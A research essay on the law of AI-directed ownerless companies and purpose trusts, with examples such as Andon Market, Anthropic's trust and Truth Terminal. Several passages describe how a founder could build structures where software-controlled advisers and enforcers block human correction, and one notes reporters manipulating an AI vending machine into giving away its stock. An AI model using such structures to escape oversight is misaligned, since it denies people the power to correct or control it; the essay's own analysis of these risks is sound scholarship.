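*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) asks what rights a computer-run company should have once it becomes a legal entity. Other scholars had concentrated on whether it could become one. Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, uses Dan-Cohen's story of a corporation that buys back its own shares, fires its employees and hands its management to computers. The company can still enforce its contracts, and it continues to support political candidates and give to local charities. Reyes argues that blockchain and machine learning now make nearly real versions of this company possible.

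Reyes argues that the law should treat artificial persons differently depending on what a particular system does and the setting in which it operates. Reyes finds that debates about artificial personhood respond to three needs: protecting human rights, upholding social values, and creating a convenient legal fiction. Convenience is a good reason to let the storage company own servers and collect unpaid bills, but it is harder to see which of these needs would justify letting it donate to a candidate for governor. The approach is more useful to lawmakers deciding what such a company may do than to a judge deciding whether it exists.

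Rhee, a law professor at the University of Florida, considers what should happen when AI becomes self-aware and can act on its own will, which is a more advanced kind of AI than Bayern's scheme needs. Rhee argues that the law could recognise such an AI as a legal person and let it manage a business, but only a private firm that is not a corporation, such as an LLC or a partnership. Corporations are excluded because they tend to matter more to the economy and can do more harm to outsiders. Rhee's conditions include federal registration and reporting, capital requirements in return for limited liability, and rules for removing AI managers.

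Federal registration would address part of LoPucki's concern, because a founder could not avoid it by choosing another state. But limiting AI to private firms would still let it run LLCs, the form Bayern's construction uses, and a private LLC can become extremely rich. The removal rules would also need to change for a company without members, because someone outside the company would need the power to dismiss the software.

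Gervais and Nay argue that "wrapping" AI in a legal form would give people a target for legal action when it causes harm, and they also propose building knowledge of the law into AI agents. LoPucki, by contrast, thinks the company would shield the algorithm from regulation. Either could be right, depending on how much money the company has. Customers whose files the storage service had lost could recover their losses from a company with $1 million, but they would gain nothing by winning a judgment against one with no assets. Rhee's capital requirement is meant to address much the same problem. The threat of losing money might not make an AI behave better, and AI Frontiers, which is sympathetic to the idea, concedes that the effect remains unclear.

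### Where the scholars agree

Most of these writers accept that existing American law allows at least one kind of company that software directs without internal human oversight. Bayern, LoPucki, Powell, and Gervais and Nay all think an LLC can work this way. Scherer appears to reject the LLC with no members but accept cross-ownership. Reyes also treats legal status as achievable. Rhee instead proposes making the AI itself a legal person.

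The scholars disagree more about how the law should respond. LoPucki regards these companies as a threat that states cannot contain, while Gervais and Nay would use them to bring AI under the courts' authority. Rhee would accept AI managers under strict conditions, and Powell would go further than Bayern by recognising autonomous systems as legal persons in their own right.

LoPucki and Powell both start from Bayern's reading of the LLC statutes, so their agreement with him is not independent confirmation of it. Scherer challenged that reading in detail. Bayern answers most of the challenge, but it remains doubtful whether the law allows a permanently memberless company, especially in New York and Delaware.

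## Trusts that serve a purpose instead of a person

A founder who does not want to risk using a memberless LLC could use a purpose trust instead. Several American states expressly allow trusts without beneficiaries, so the founder need not rely on a clause that legislators probably wrote for bereaved families. Charitable trusts also serve a purpose, but "purpose trust" usually means a non-charitable one.

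Suppose the founder of the storage service transfers its servers, software rights and bank account to a trustee, with instructions to keep the service running. The trustee holds title to everything but may spend the money only for that purpose, and no human is a beneficiary.

Unlike an LLC, a trust is not a legal person. *Should Trusts Be Legal Persons?* (Hofri-Winogradow, 2026) describes common-law trusts as relationships, although tax law and the rules on who can sue often treat them as persons, and some trusts appoint a board and a chief executive. *Upon Further Consideration* explains that American courts have nevertheless resisted treating trusts as separate entities. The founder therefore has to find a trustee before software can direct anything.

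### The beneficiary principle

English courts have refused to enforce most purpose trusts for more than two centuries. Brown and Iwobi, in *Private purpose trusts in England and Wales*, trace the rule to *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), which concerned a gift to the bishop for purposes of "benevolence and liberality". The court held that the gift was not charitable and was therefore void, so the property went to the next of kin. A trust had to be "under the Court's control", meaning a judge could review how the trustee ran it and order a remedy for mismanagement.

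If the bishop had spent the trust money on a carriage for himself, nobody would have had a right to complain, and a judge would have struggled to decide whether the purchase was liberal enough. But the beneficiary of an education trust could ask the court for a specific sum.

The rule, which became known as the beneficiary principle, is that a private trust needs someone in whose favour a court can order the trustee to perform. A judge applied it in 1952 in *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, holding that there must be "somebody who could enforce" a right to the property. Five years later, George Bernard Shaw's bequest for a new 40-letter alphabet failed under the same rule.

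Brown and Iwobi point out that the attorney general's role in charitable trusts shows that the person who enforces a trust need not benefit from it. Modern purpose trust statutes extend this idea by letting the founder name a private person to enforce the trust.

### Horses, graves and time limits

The old law had exceptions for animals and graves. The Student Lawyer, a guide for law students, describes *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), in which a man left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite horse. The court upheld the trust because the person entitled to the rest of the estate could enforce it. That person had a reason to stop the executor from keeping the money, but less reason to check that the executor looked after the horse well.

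English law also limits how long these trusts can last. According to The Society of Will Writers' *Purpose Trusts*, a trust to maintain a grave forever is void, but one that lasts 21 years is valid. That is also long enough for a trust to care for most dogs and cats, but it may be too short for a tortoise. The full common-law limit is the lifetime of someone alive when the trust begins, plus 21 years. Parliament set a 125-year period for most other trusts in 2009 but left the older limit in place for purpose trusts.

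A time limit matters more when a trust has no beneficiaries. Beneficiaries can often end a trust early and share out the property if they all agree, but a trust to care for a horse or a grave has nobody to make that agreement. Without a limit, the founder's instructions could tie up the money long after anyone cared about them.

American common law was a little more permissive. It allowed "honorary" trusts, which a trustee could carry out voluntarily but nobody could enforce. An honorary trust would protect the storage service poorly, because the founder would depend entirely on the trustee's conscience.

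### How statutes replaced the beneficiary

The Uniform Trust Code is another model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, and thirty-six states have adopted it, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Section 409, which the Kansas Judicial Council reproduces with the official comments, allows a trust for a non-charitable purpose without a definite beneficiary. The trust document can appoint someone to enforce the trust, and if it does not, a court can. This person, whom lawyers now often call the enforcer, receives the notices and gives the consents that a beneficiary otherwise would.

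The drafters had modest purposes in mind. Their main example of a specific purpose is the care of a cemetery plot. The section bars enforcement after 21 years, a number the drafters put in brackets to show that states could choose another. The Montana Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* (2023) keeps the 21-year limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* also terminates the trust at that point and requires the trustee to distribute what is left. In Illinois the storage service could add about $2.1 million to its savings, before interest, and would then have to stop.

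Other states dropped the limit. Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus* describes how states competed for trust business by weakening the rule against perpetuities, which restricts how far into the future an owner can tie up property. By the end of the twentieth century, nearly two-thirds of American jurisdictions had modified, limited or repealed the rule. South Dakota's trust companies managed more than $367 billion by the end of 2020. Cronan writes about family trusts, which have human beneficiaries, but the competition is much like the one LoPucki describes for company registrations.

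Business owners had their own reasons to want looser rules. The Oregon State Bar (2025) explains that a purpose trust can own a company so that the people making the company's decisions do not profit personally from them, and it considers section 409's restrictions a problem for this use.

| Law | Permitted purposes | Time limit | Enforcer | Money beyond the purpose's needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
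| Uniform Trust Code | Valid purposes that are not capricious | 21 years, or another period the state chooses | Someone the trust document names, or a court appointee | A court can release it to whomever the document names, otherwise to the founder or the founder's successors |
| Delaware | Any purpose "not impossible of attainment" | None in the purpose trust section | The same, and the document can give one person the exclusive right to enforce | No rule for releasing it before the trust ends |
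| South Dakota | Any lawful purpose, including the upkeep or promotion of property | None | The same, but the trustee cannot also be the enforcer | A court may reduce a fund that "substantially exceeds" the need |
| Wyoming | Valid non-charitable purposes | No common-law limit | Someone the document names, a trust adviser or protector, or a court appointee | The same as under the uniform code |

Offshore jurisdictions allowed purpose trusts earlier than some of these states. Brown and Iwobi report that the Cayman Islands' Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law of 1997 uses an enforcer and became a model for lawmakers elsewhere. The Scottish Law Commission cited the Cayman law in recommending what became Scotland's Trusts and Succession Act of 2024. The commission compared the enforcer to the Lord Advocate, the public official who can enforce Scottish charitable trusts. Scots law never formally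 adopted the rule against perpetuities, and the 2024 Act also removed old limits on accumulating income.

Alexandra Braun, a legal scholar who criticised the Scottish bill, warned that such trusts could create funds that are "unowned". Neither the founder's creditors nor the trustee's can reach the property, and no beneficiary has a claim to it. Brown and Iwobi reply that a Scottish court can redirect the money if carrying out the purpose becomes impossible, impracticable, unlawful, contrary to public policy or inappropriate. That power helps when a purpose has failed, but it does much less about a trust that is working as the founder intended and growing richer every year, unless a judge considers that inappropriate.

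### When the fund is larger than the purpose needs

A rule in the uniform code could stop a purpose trust from accumulating wealth. The trustee may spend the trust's property only on its intended use. If a court finds that the trust holds more than that use requires, the excess goes to the founder, or to whoever inherits from the founder if the founder has died, unless the trust document says otherwise.

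Suppose the storage service costs $50,000 a year to run, and the trustee can earn 4% a year after inflation. A fund of $1.25 million would pay for the service indefinitely. If the trust held $3 million, the founder's daughter could ask a court to find that the other $1.75 million was surplus and, if she were the only heir, to release it to her.

This is much weaker than a payout rule. The trustee has no annual duty to give money away, and nothing happens until someone persuades a court that the trust holds too much. The founder can also decide in advance who receives the excess. The official comments describe its disposition as "within the settlor's control", so the founder could direct it to a second purpose trust or to an LLC run by the same program. The daughter would then get nothing and would have little reason to sue.

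A founder might go further and try to exclude the rule on surplus funds. Under the Wyoming Legislature's *Title 4*, the terms of a trust override everything in the trust code except a list of mandatory rules, and the surplus rule is not on the list. This argument resembles Bayern's about the 90-day limit for memberless LLCs and has a similar weakness, because the rule's omission is weak evidence that legislators wanted unlimited accumulation. The list also preserves a court's power to act as necessary "in the interests of justice", which a judge could rely on if the fund seemed absurdly large.

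Some states changed the rule when they adopted the code. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary* has no 21-year limit but keeps the provision on surplus funds, so that provision is the main internal check on a Hawaiian trust's growth. The Kansas drafting committee changed "must" to "may" in the provision that sends the surplus to the founder or the founder's successors, which seems to leave more room for the money to stay in the trust.

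South Dakota's rule is more lenient. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Judicial reduction of property transferred to trustee*, a court may reduce the fund if it "substantially exceeds" what the purpose requires, but should first consider letting the trust run for a reasonable time. The amount removed goes where the trust document directs. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Distribution of property upon termination of purpose of trust*, if the document gives no direction, the amount passes under the founder's will or to the founder's heirs.

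The South Dakota rule may not cover profits. A court may reduce "the amount of the property transferred to the trustee", which may refer only to the founder's original contribution. The test applies to the whole fund, which suggests that profits are covered. But the South Dakota Legislature's *Trusts for noncharitable purposes* also abolishes any rule restricting the accumulation of income, and a trustee defending $10 million of retained profit would cite that provision.

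Delaware has no equivalent rule. Section 3556 of its trust law, as reproduced on the legal database Counsel Stack, restricts the property to its intended use and deals with leftovers only when the trust terminates. A trustee could hold $50 million for a job that needs $1 million, and nothing in the section would give anyone a claim to the difference. Delaware courts can change a trust's purpose, according to Justia's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), but that power applies when the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust no longer serves it, not when the trust has too much money. Delaware is therefore a very good place for a rich purpose trust, although it is an awkward one for a memberless LLC.

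### A trustee that follows software

William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that AI systems sold as advisers or companions encourage the kind of reliance on which fiduciary duties of loyalty and care have always depended. Even if courts imposed these duties on AI, software could not be a trustee, because a duty of loyalty would not enable it to hold title to property. A trust can exist for a while without a trustee, according to the comments to the Uniform Trust Code, but nobody could sign a lease for it during that time.

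A founder who tried to make a software-directed LLC the trustee would have to deal with regulators. For one kind of asset-protection trust, for example, Wyoming requires the trustee to be someone who lives in the state, a person the state has authorised to act as a trustee, or a regulated financial institution. A founder might try to get around this with a private trust company, which normally serves a single family. Wyoming LLC Attorney, a law firm that sells such structures, suggests that a purpose trust can own a private trust company. The trust could then own its trustee, much as Bayern's two LLCs own each other. But any authority that had to license the company would probably ask who was running it.

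The easier course is to appoint an ordinary human or corporate trustee and bind it to follow the program. Many states allow a "directed" trust, in which someone other than the trustee decides how to invest or spend. In Wyoming, this role must go to a "person", a term that includes LLCs but not software. The founder could therefore name an LLC as trust adviser and let the program direct the LLC. If the trustee has no say over the adviser's decisions, the adviser takes on fiduciary duties that the trust document cannot remove.

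The founder could instead leave out the adviser and have the trust's terms require the trustee to buy whatever storage capacity the program orders. South Dakota seems to allow this. The South Dakota Legislature's *Discretion of trustee of purpose trust* gives the trustee full discretion over spending "except as otherwise provided" in the trust document, so a formula could replace that discretion. Leaving the trustee with little to do would not necessarily invalidate the trust, since the comments to the uniform code allow a trustee's duties to be passive.

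None of these statutes mentions software, so a judge would have to decide whether a program's output is an acceptable term. Even if it is, no document in Wyoming can excuse a trustee from acting in good faith and in accordance with the trust's purposes. If the program ordered the trustee to send $1 million to a stranger's account, the trustee would have to ask how this kept the storage service running, and should refuse if there was no good answer. An order to pay an unusually high price for servers would be harder to judge, and a cautious trustee might simply obey.

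### Who watches the trustee

The enforcer is supposed to notice when a trustee neglects the purpose. The South Dakota Legislature's *Enforcement of purpose of trust by enforcer* lets the enforcer demand information and accounts from the trustee and object to any matter concerning the trust. The Legislature's *Classification and Creation of Trusts* lists a general exemption for purpose trusts from filings, reports and accounting, with some exceptions, so perhaps nobody else will see the accounts if the enforcer does not ask for them.

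An LLC could probably be the enforcer. The uniform code and Delaware's law both refer to a "person", and Wyoming's law expressly defines that word to include LLCs. The founder could then appoint two companies directed by the same program, one to advise the trustee and the other to supervise the trustee. If the program's output led the trust to overpay for servers, the supervising company would object only if the program's output also directed it to.

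South Dakota comes closest to preventing this. The enforcer there has a fiduciary duty to enforce the purpose and cannot also be the trustee or the adviser who decides on distributions. Using one LLC as trustee and another as enforcer would satisfy the literal wording of the rule against holding both roles. A judge might still remove an enforcer that never enforced anything, but only if someone brought the matter to court.

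In Delaware the founder can make that harder. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) summarises amendments, signed in August 2025, that gave the enforcer a formal place in the state's trust law. By default, a person with a particular interest in the purpose can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint or remove an enforcer. The trust document can take this right away and can give the enforcer, or somebody else, exclusive standing to enforce the trust. If the storage service declined, long-standing customers could then be unable to sue over the trust's purpose, because only a company controlled by the program would have that right.

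Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 89*, a founder may also sue to enforce a non-charitable trust or designate others to do so, including people not yet born. This helps a founder who wants human supervision to continue. A founder who wants none can presumably give the company the exclusive right to enforce the trust. By default, every serving enforcer must also consent, or at least not object, before anyone can modify the trust under Delaware's consent procedure, so a software-controlled enforcer could block changes that would weaken the software's position.

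### A trust that owns an LLC

Combining the two structures solves some of the problems of each. The founder forms an LLC whose operating agreement requires it to follow the program's decisions, then transfers the membership to the trustee of a purpose trust. The LLC now has a member, so the rules on memberless companies do not apply, even in Delaware or New York. South Dakota allows "any property" to go into a purpose trust, and purpose trusts already own companies. The trustee receives any profits the LLC distributes but can spend them only on the trust's purpose.

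The LLC also makes a surplus harder to extract. If the storage company keeps $100,000 a year for ten years, the cash belongs to the company, and the trustee holds only a membership interest. A judge could value that interest at about $1 million and decide the purpose needs much less. But to release the excess, the trustee would have to sell part of the interest or get the company to pay a distribution, which the operating agreement might allow only on the program's instruction.

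The drawback is that the company again has an owner of sorts, the trustee, who has a sole member's usual powers over it. The founder can restrict those powers and forbid the trustee to interfere with the program. Even so, a trustee who stood by while the program ruined the company would struggle to argue that this served the purpose of keeping the service going. The combined structure has a much firmer legal basis than a memberless LLC, but it is less independent because it includes a person with a duty to step in.

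### "Maintain and expand this system"

A storage service has customers, so its purpose is not hard to defend. A founder might prefer a broader purpose, such as "maintain and expand this system", which does not require the software to be useful to anyone.

According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Trust for care of animal, care of other property*, a trust is valid in South Dakota if it is for the "maintenance, promotion, continuation", furtherance or preservation of any property. This covers servers and the copyright in a program, since both are property. The trust can also hold the property it exists to look after, so the software could be part of the fund that pays for its upkeep. The main remaining condition is that the purpose be lawful. Delaware requires only that the purpose be possible to achieve, as buying another server plainly is.

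The uniform code is less permissive, and its official comments treat a "frivolous or capricious" purpose as contrary to public policy. A court might well accept a trust that preserves a historically important program, as it might accept one for a rare aircraft. A trust for a system that spends all its income on making itself larger is more likely to be judged frivolous or capricious. The Scottish Law Commission thought a trust should confer an "identifiable benefit", which would be difficult to show for such a system. Bayern and colleagues had a similar doubt about a Swiss foundation that ran a program for its own sake.

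The word "expand" also makes a surplus harder to prove than "maintain" does. A trust to maintain the service has a budget, which gives a judge a figure to compare with the fund. A trust to expand it can always use more money, so the trustee could argue that no surplus exists, however rich the trust becomes. A judge could answer by reading "expand" to mean reasonable growth, or by asking what the trustee plans to buy. If $40 million had been sitting in bonds for ten years, the claim that expansion needed it would be hard to believe.

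The same vagueness weakens enforcement. An enforcer can tell whether the servers are running, but would struggle to say how slowly a system must grow before the trustee has neglected a duty to expand it. A similar difficulty decided *Morice*, although the uniform code is less strict and even allows trusts whose purposes the trustee selects.

### Crawford on AI companions

Bridget Crawford (2026) discusses a similar trust in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*. An AI companion is a program that someone talks to as a friend or partner, and its user might want to leave money to keep it running forever. Crawford thinks current law "most likely" permits such a trust. A trustee, rather than the companion, would control the money and spend it on the companion's upkeep, much as the executor in *Pettingall* was supposed to spend £50 a year on the horse.

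Crawford argues that the beneficiary principle was a means of enforcement, ensuring that someone with a legal claim was watching the trustee, and never a coherent theory of human flourishing. Much of the older law supports this view. The court in *Morice* worried about its own control over the trust, and the trust in *Pettingall* succeeded because somebody could sue. Other scholars give the principle more weight. Lionel Smith, whom Brown and Iwobi quote, considers the requirement that a private trust benefit its beneficiaries part of the "mandatory core" of trust law. Smith thinks an enforcer cannot fully replace the beneficiaries, although many legislatures have changed the rule by statute.

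Crawford's reading makes purpose trusts easier to explain, but she does not welcome their spread. She argues that the law has moved from protecting beneficiaries to carrying out the founder's wishes, and that this shift displaces people who hold rights and concentrates power in trustees. She would reclassify and rename purpose trusts, impose stricter fiduciary duties and more oversight, limit how long they last, and cap the resources a founder can dedicate to them. A cap would matter most in Delaware, where section 3556 sets no limit on how much a trustee can hold for a small purpose.

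Crawford's argument also suggests a way to challenge the trust whose adviser and enforcer both follow the same program. If the beneficiary's role was to watch the trustee independently, an enforcer controlled by the software cannot fill that role, even if it meets every statutory requirement. A court that accepted her history would have a good reason to appoint a different enforcer.

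## Ownerless entities and AI-run businesses that already exist

Lawyers have set up ownerless companies for decades, normally with people in charge. More recently, a few developers have let AI systems manage shops or attract money, while people kept ownership.

### Nonprofits without members

American nonprofit law commonly lets a corporation have no members. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has none under its bylaws. A board of trustees makes its decisions and appoints new trustees, some of them after a vote by Wikipedia's volunteers. In 2024 the foundation had net assets of more than $250 million, and nobody had an owner's claim to any of them.

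Rich legal persons without owners are therefore not unusual. But state laws generally require a nonprofit's directors to be human, and most large nonprofits must also follow charity rules. As a nonprofit, the storage service would need a human board and could not run purely for its own benefit.

### Finance companies that nobody wants to own

Banks use ownerless companies, which lawyers call orphan companies, when they sell bonds backed by mortgages. The bank sells the mortgages to a new company, which pays for them by issuing the bonds. Investors do not want the bank's creditors to claim the mortgages if the bank fails, so the bank avoids owning the company. A trustee holds the company's shares instead, either for charity or, in places such as the Cayman Islands, in a purpose trust.

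The directors usually come from a firm that supplies them to hundreds of similar companies. They have little to decide because the contracts set out who gets paid from each month's mortgage receipts and in what order, much as an operating agreement might require the storage company to follow a program. Most of what remains goes back to the bank as fees or as a delayed part of the price for the mortgages.

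The British bank Northern Rock used a group of these companies, called Granite, to finance more than £40 billion of mortgages. When the bank ran into trouble in 2007, journalists found that the trust holding Granite's shares named a small Down's syndrome charity in north-east England as a beneficiary. The charity had not known about the trust and had received nothing from it.

Granite shows that investors will trust a company with billions when its shareholder is a trustee with no stake in the outcome. It is a poor model for growing wealth, because the contracts leave almost no surplus in the company. Investors also knew exactly which assets backed their bonds, which would not be true if a program could spend the money freely.

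### Cayman foundation companies

In 2017, the Cayman Islands passed a law creating the foundation company, a legal person that can continue after its last member leaves if its constitution allows this. The law settles a question that Bayern had to argue from what American statutes leave unsaid. The constitution must forbid dividends to members. A company with no members must still have at least one supervisor, who can attend and vote at general meetings.

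This suits the storage service better than a Delaware LLC, because the legislature plainly meant the company to be able to continue without members. Cayman law also allows one company to be a director of another, so a founder could try to put a software-directed LLC on the board. The main practical obstacle is probably the company secretary, who must hold a local licence to provide company management services. Licensed firms must run anti-money-laundering checks on clients and would ask who was behind the LLC.

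Many foundation companies serve decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group whose participants vote with cryptocurrency tokens, while programs on a blockchain carry out some of the decisions. The DAO often has no legal personality, so it uses a foundation company to sign contracts and hold property. The ENS Foundation, for example, represents a service that sells readable names for cryptocurrency addresses. The foundation has no owner in the usual sense, but the service's many token holders can vote to appoint or remove its directors.

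### LLCs for blockchain organisations

Some American states let a DAO become a legal person directly. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, notes that several have passed laws recognising businesses governed by blockchain software. Vermont's law dates from 2018, Wyoming's from 2021, Tennessee's from 2022 and Utah's from 2023.

Wyoming's original law came closest to Bayern's idea. It let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" LLC, managed by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The program had to be updatable, and the LLC would dissolve if it took no action for a year. In 2022 the legislature amended the law so that members manage the LLC by default, either alone or together with smart contracts. In 2024 Wyoming added a nonprofit form for DAOs that requires at least 100 members.

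These statutes let software make a company's decisions, but they assume that the company has members and set rules for how they vote. The statutes were also written for programs much simpler than an AI agent. A smart contract that releases money after a vote applies a fixed rule, and the token holders make the choice.

### Patagonia

In September 2022, Patagonia founder Yvon Chouinard and his family gave away the outdoor clothing company, which was worth about $3 billion. They transferred all the voting shares, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carry no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that funds environmental work and can also spend money on politics.

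The trust chooses Patagonia's board and is supposed to protect the company's values. Patagonia pays the profits it does not reinvest to Holdfast as dividends, which it expected to be about $100 million a year, and no human has an owner's claim to that money.

Patagonia is the best evidence that a large trading business can operate without a human owner. Unlike an orphan finance company, it has shops, employees and competitors. But the Chouinard family and its advisers continued to guide the trust, so people who knew the business could still replace a bad board. The family also arranged for the profits to go to Holdfast. If the storage service copied the voting trust but not Holdfast, its surplus would stay in the company.

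### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The AI company Anthropic uses a purpose trust to control its board. The lawyers who drafted the trust, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, described it publicly in 2023 in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They say it falls under section 3556 of Delaware's trust law. Its purpose matches the company's, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

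The trust holds a special class of share, Class T. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, explains that this class lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no economic rights, such as a claim to the company's profits.

The share offering in November left this power in place. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and a single new share gives an LLC belonging to the seven co-founders 50.1% of that vote. That share has no claim on profits either, but the ordinary shares sold to the public do, so Anthropic is not an ownerless vehicle. The company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it, and its shareholders own the economic value of that money.

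The trustees are closer to the self-perpetuating body a founder might want. They appoint new trustees by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the other three trustees in October as the health executive Neil Buddy Shah, the policy researcher Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. The fifth seat was vacant then and when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

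In 2023 Morley and colleagues wrote that the company could enforce the trust, as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its equity for long enough. These enforcers have the means to sue, but they have a financial interest in the company, so they might act more quickly if the trustees damaged the business than if they let it neglect its public purpose. Members of the public have no role in enforcing the trust.

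The trust's power also has limits that outsiders cannot fully check. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) finds nothing in the company's charter, as it stood in early October, that lets shareholders override the trust, and infers that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

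Investors have bought shares in one of the world's most valuable companies even though a Delaware purpose trust can hold decisive votes in it, which is a useful precedent for the storage service. But that trust has human trustees, and people apparently have a way to override them. Investors would be much less willing to buy if the trust had neither.

| Entity | Who decides | Who can sue if the managers go wrong | Where surplus goes |
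|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit without members | Its board | Usually a director or the state attorney general | It stays in the nonprofit, for its purposes |
| Orphan finance company | Hired directors, within detailed contracts | Mainly the bondholders, through their trustee | Mostly back to the bank |
| Cayman foundation company | Its directors | A supervisor, or others with rights under the constitution | To the company's purposes or beneficiaries, and not to members as dividends |
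| Blockchain LLC | Its members, with software carrying out some decisions | Its members | To its members, unless they agree otherwise |
| Patagonia | A board that the purpose trust chooses | Holdfast as a shareholder, or anyone entitled to enforce the trust | To Holdfast |
| Anthropic | A board with a majority that the purpose trust elects | Shareholders; under the 2023 terms, the company or long-term stockholders can enforce the trust | To shareholders, if the company distributes it |

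### Andon Market

The best-documented business with an AI manager is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 and sells books, games, candles and snacks. The manager is an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the AI company Andon Labs, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card.

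At Andon Market, the AI agent Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff. Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* describes Luna as having complete control, while the founders can watch. However, Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. The shop's website calls it "AI-owned" and gives Luna the title of owner, but the founders signed the lease.

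The first dismissal began with Luna's recommendation in August 2026 to fire a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), people at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna acted more like a manager who needs approval from head office than like an owner.

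Thirteen days after the shop opened, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue and consignment deals with local artists. By September the shop was losing money quickly. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGate, who found that the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 and that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. The reporter also wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" Luna's decisions.

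At that rate, about $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last until roughly spring 2027, about two years before the lease ends. It may last longer, because a new shop has one-off set-up costs. The monthly figure may also understate the shop's full costs, because it is unclear how much of the human supervision Luna's budget pays for. One shop assistant told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store".

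### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs ran a similar experiment with a different model. In mid-April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona had a budget of $21,000. By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000.

Mona did much of the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor tables. It was worse at purchasing, ordering 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that Mona lost track of earlier orders because the model could take into account only a limited amount of text at once.

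Six months later the café was still struggling. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the AI cost at least as much as the café earned.

These losses continue an older pattern. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents often put pleasing customers ahead of making money. Reporters from *The Wall Street Journal* exploited a similar weakness when they persuaded an AI-run vending machine to give away its entire stock.

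The storage service would avoid some of these problems. It has no bread to order or shop assistants to supervise, its products are standard, and it can check its costs against its revenue every hour. A failing café in Stockholm is therefore weak evidence that an AI could not run an online business at a profit. The vending machine is a more worrying precedent, because customers could try the same trick on any agent that sets its own prices. Andon Labs can restock a machine or close a café, but nobody would have the same reason to step in if customers talked an ownerless storage service into giving away five years of storage.

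More experiments are likely. In September 2026 Andon Labs announced Pion, a platform that lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, banking and a phone. It released Pion as a research preview with a waiting list. Customers will presumably still own their businesses, but a founder who wanted to follow Bayern's four steps would no longer need to build the software.

### Truth Terminal

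Truth Terminal, the AI system best known for its own supposed wealth, got that wealth from people who sent it cryptocurrency, not from running a business. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created the chatbot, which posts on the social network X. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange of posts. That October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, based on a joke religion that the bot had been promoting, and people sent tokens to a wallet associated with the bot.

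The bot's posts helped make GOAT popular. In November 2024 the total value of all GOAT tokens briefly passed $1 billion. At that price, the wallet's share made Truth Terminal a millionaire on paper, which made headlines. The token later lost more than 90% of its peak value.

They also said little about who owned the wallet. Ayrey controlled access to it, so the bot could ask for a payment but not make one against his wishes. He has since described a nonprofit called the Truth Collective, which is meant to look after the bot's assets until the law lets an AI own itself. If it works as he describes, a legal person with human managers holds the property, as at the Wikimedia Foundation, and the AI has no legal claim to it.

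Truth Terminal still matters because it shows how an AI-controlled vehicle could become rich without being good at business. Andon Labs' agents have struggled to sell enough coffee to cover their costs, but strangers gave Truth Terminal valuable tokens because they found it entertaining or hoped to profit from the attention. A founder could also leave an ownerless company $10 million, which the company would only have to avoid wasting, an easier task than earning it.

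### Has anyone combined the two?

There is no publicly documented case of an AI controlling a company or trust that no human owns. Patagonia and the Wikimedia Foundation have no human owners, but people run them. The AI agents Luna and Mona manage real businesses, but Andon Labs is responsible for both. Truth Terminal comes closest because a nonprofit is meant to look after its assets, but people decide what happens to those assets.

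An undocumented case could exist, since a founder who had left a memberless company would have little reason to announce it. But a sizable company would need a bank, suppliers and a tax return, so somebody would probably have noticed a wealthy LLC with nobody to sign on its behalf.

The individual pieces seem practical. Banks lend through orphan companies, a purpose trust controls Patagonia, and an AI agent can hire staff and pay suppliers. But no one has tested whether these pieces would work together if nobody had the power to correct the agent, and experiments so far suggest that it would need correcting often.

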